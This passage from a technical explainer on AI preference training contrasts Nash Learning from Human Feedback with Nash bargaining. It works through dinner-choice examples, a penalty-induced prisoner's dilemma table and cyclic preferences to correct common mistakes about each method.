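In the earlier stew-and-curry example with a penalty weight of 0.25, NLHF raised stew from 50% to about 60%, so the vegetarians' utility fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Bargaining with the reference model's results as the disagreement point would have left the policy at 50–50. So a team using NLHF can't promise that every group will do at least as well as it did under the reference model.

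### Mistakes about the two players

NLHF trains a model through a game, but the policies in that game don't exchange offers or learn what the other side wants, so the game itself gives little reason to expect the model to negotiate or cooperate well with other agents. NLHF could still teach some negotiating skill if people compared negotiation messages and preferred the effective ones, but the skill would come from those comparisons rather than from the equilibrium.

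Anantaprayoon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that general preference training isn't enough. They trained another model on the same Collective Agency objective without negotiation, and it resolved conflicts better than the original model in only about 40% of comparisons. They didn't use NLHF to train it, so the result is a reason to test negotiation separately, but it doesn't show that NLHF harms negotiation.

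Even agents built to negotiate can reach an equilibrium without reaching a good bargain. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) proposes a method for finding an egalitarian bargaining solution, but guarantees convergence to it only under strong assumptions. Under mild assumptions, it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. A team that plans to let a model buy or schedule things for its users should therefore test it against varied partners and measure what each side gains.

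NLHF's two policies can't end up in a prisoner's dilemma, because their payoffs always add up to one. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* describes a variant of that dilemma in which the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint outcome.

The penalties have to be included in the right way for this to hold. NLHF adds each player's penalty to the other player's payoff, but the formula in MNPO charges each player only for its own. With two players, an even reference and a penalty weight of 0.25, the dinner game then becomes a small prisoner's dilemma:

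| | Other stays at 50% stew | Other moves to 60% stew |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50% stew | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Move to 60% stew | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The numbers are the row player's payoffs. Moving always adds 0.005 to a player's own payoff, but if both players move, each gets 0.495 instead of 0.5.

This doesn't matter to the people using the model, because the missing 0.005 is only the penalty. The equilibrium policy is the same as in NLHF, since the other player's penalty never affects a player's best reply. A team that tried to fix the dilemma by making the two policies cooperate would keep both at the reference policy and learn nothing from the votes. The vegetable pie is the example to worry about, because the loss there falls on the people rather than the policies.

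### A mistake about bargaining and cycles

The last mistake is to think that Nash bargaining resolves cyclic preferences. Whether it can depends on whose preferences form the cycle.

In the three-dish circle, each person's ranking is consistent and only the pooled votes form a cycle. Bargaining works there because it never uses the pooled votes.

If one party's own choices form a cycle, no utilities fit them, so Nash bargaining, which requires utilities, can't be applied. Training software may not reveal the cycle, because a Bradley–Terry fit still produces scores for the party. Those scores depend on which pairs the team asked about, but bargaining would use them as if they measured the party's interests. The team should check for cycles within each party before fitting utilities, and consider an equilibrium method if the cycles persist when people answer the same questions again.

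### Describing each method correctly

A team that has used one of the two methods could describe it like this:

> We used NLHF to train one policy toward the equilibrium of a game between two policies. No other policy should therefore win more than half of the pooled population's votes against it, apart from the effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

> We used Nash bargaining to choose the policy that maximizes the weighted product of the named groups' gains in utility over what each group would get without an agreement.
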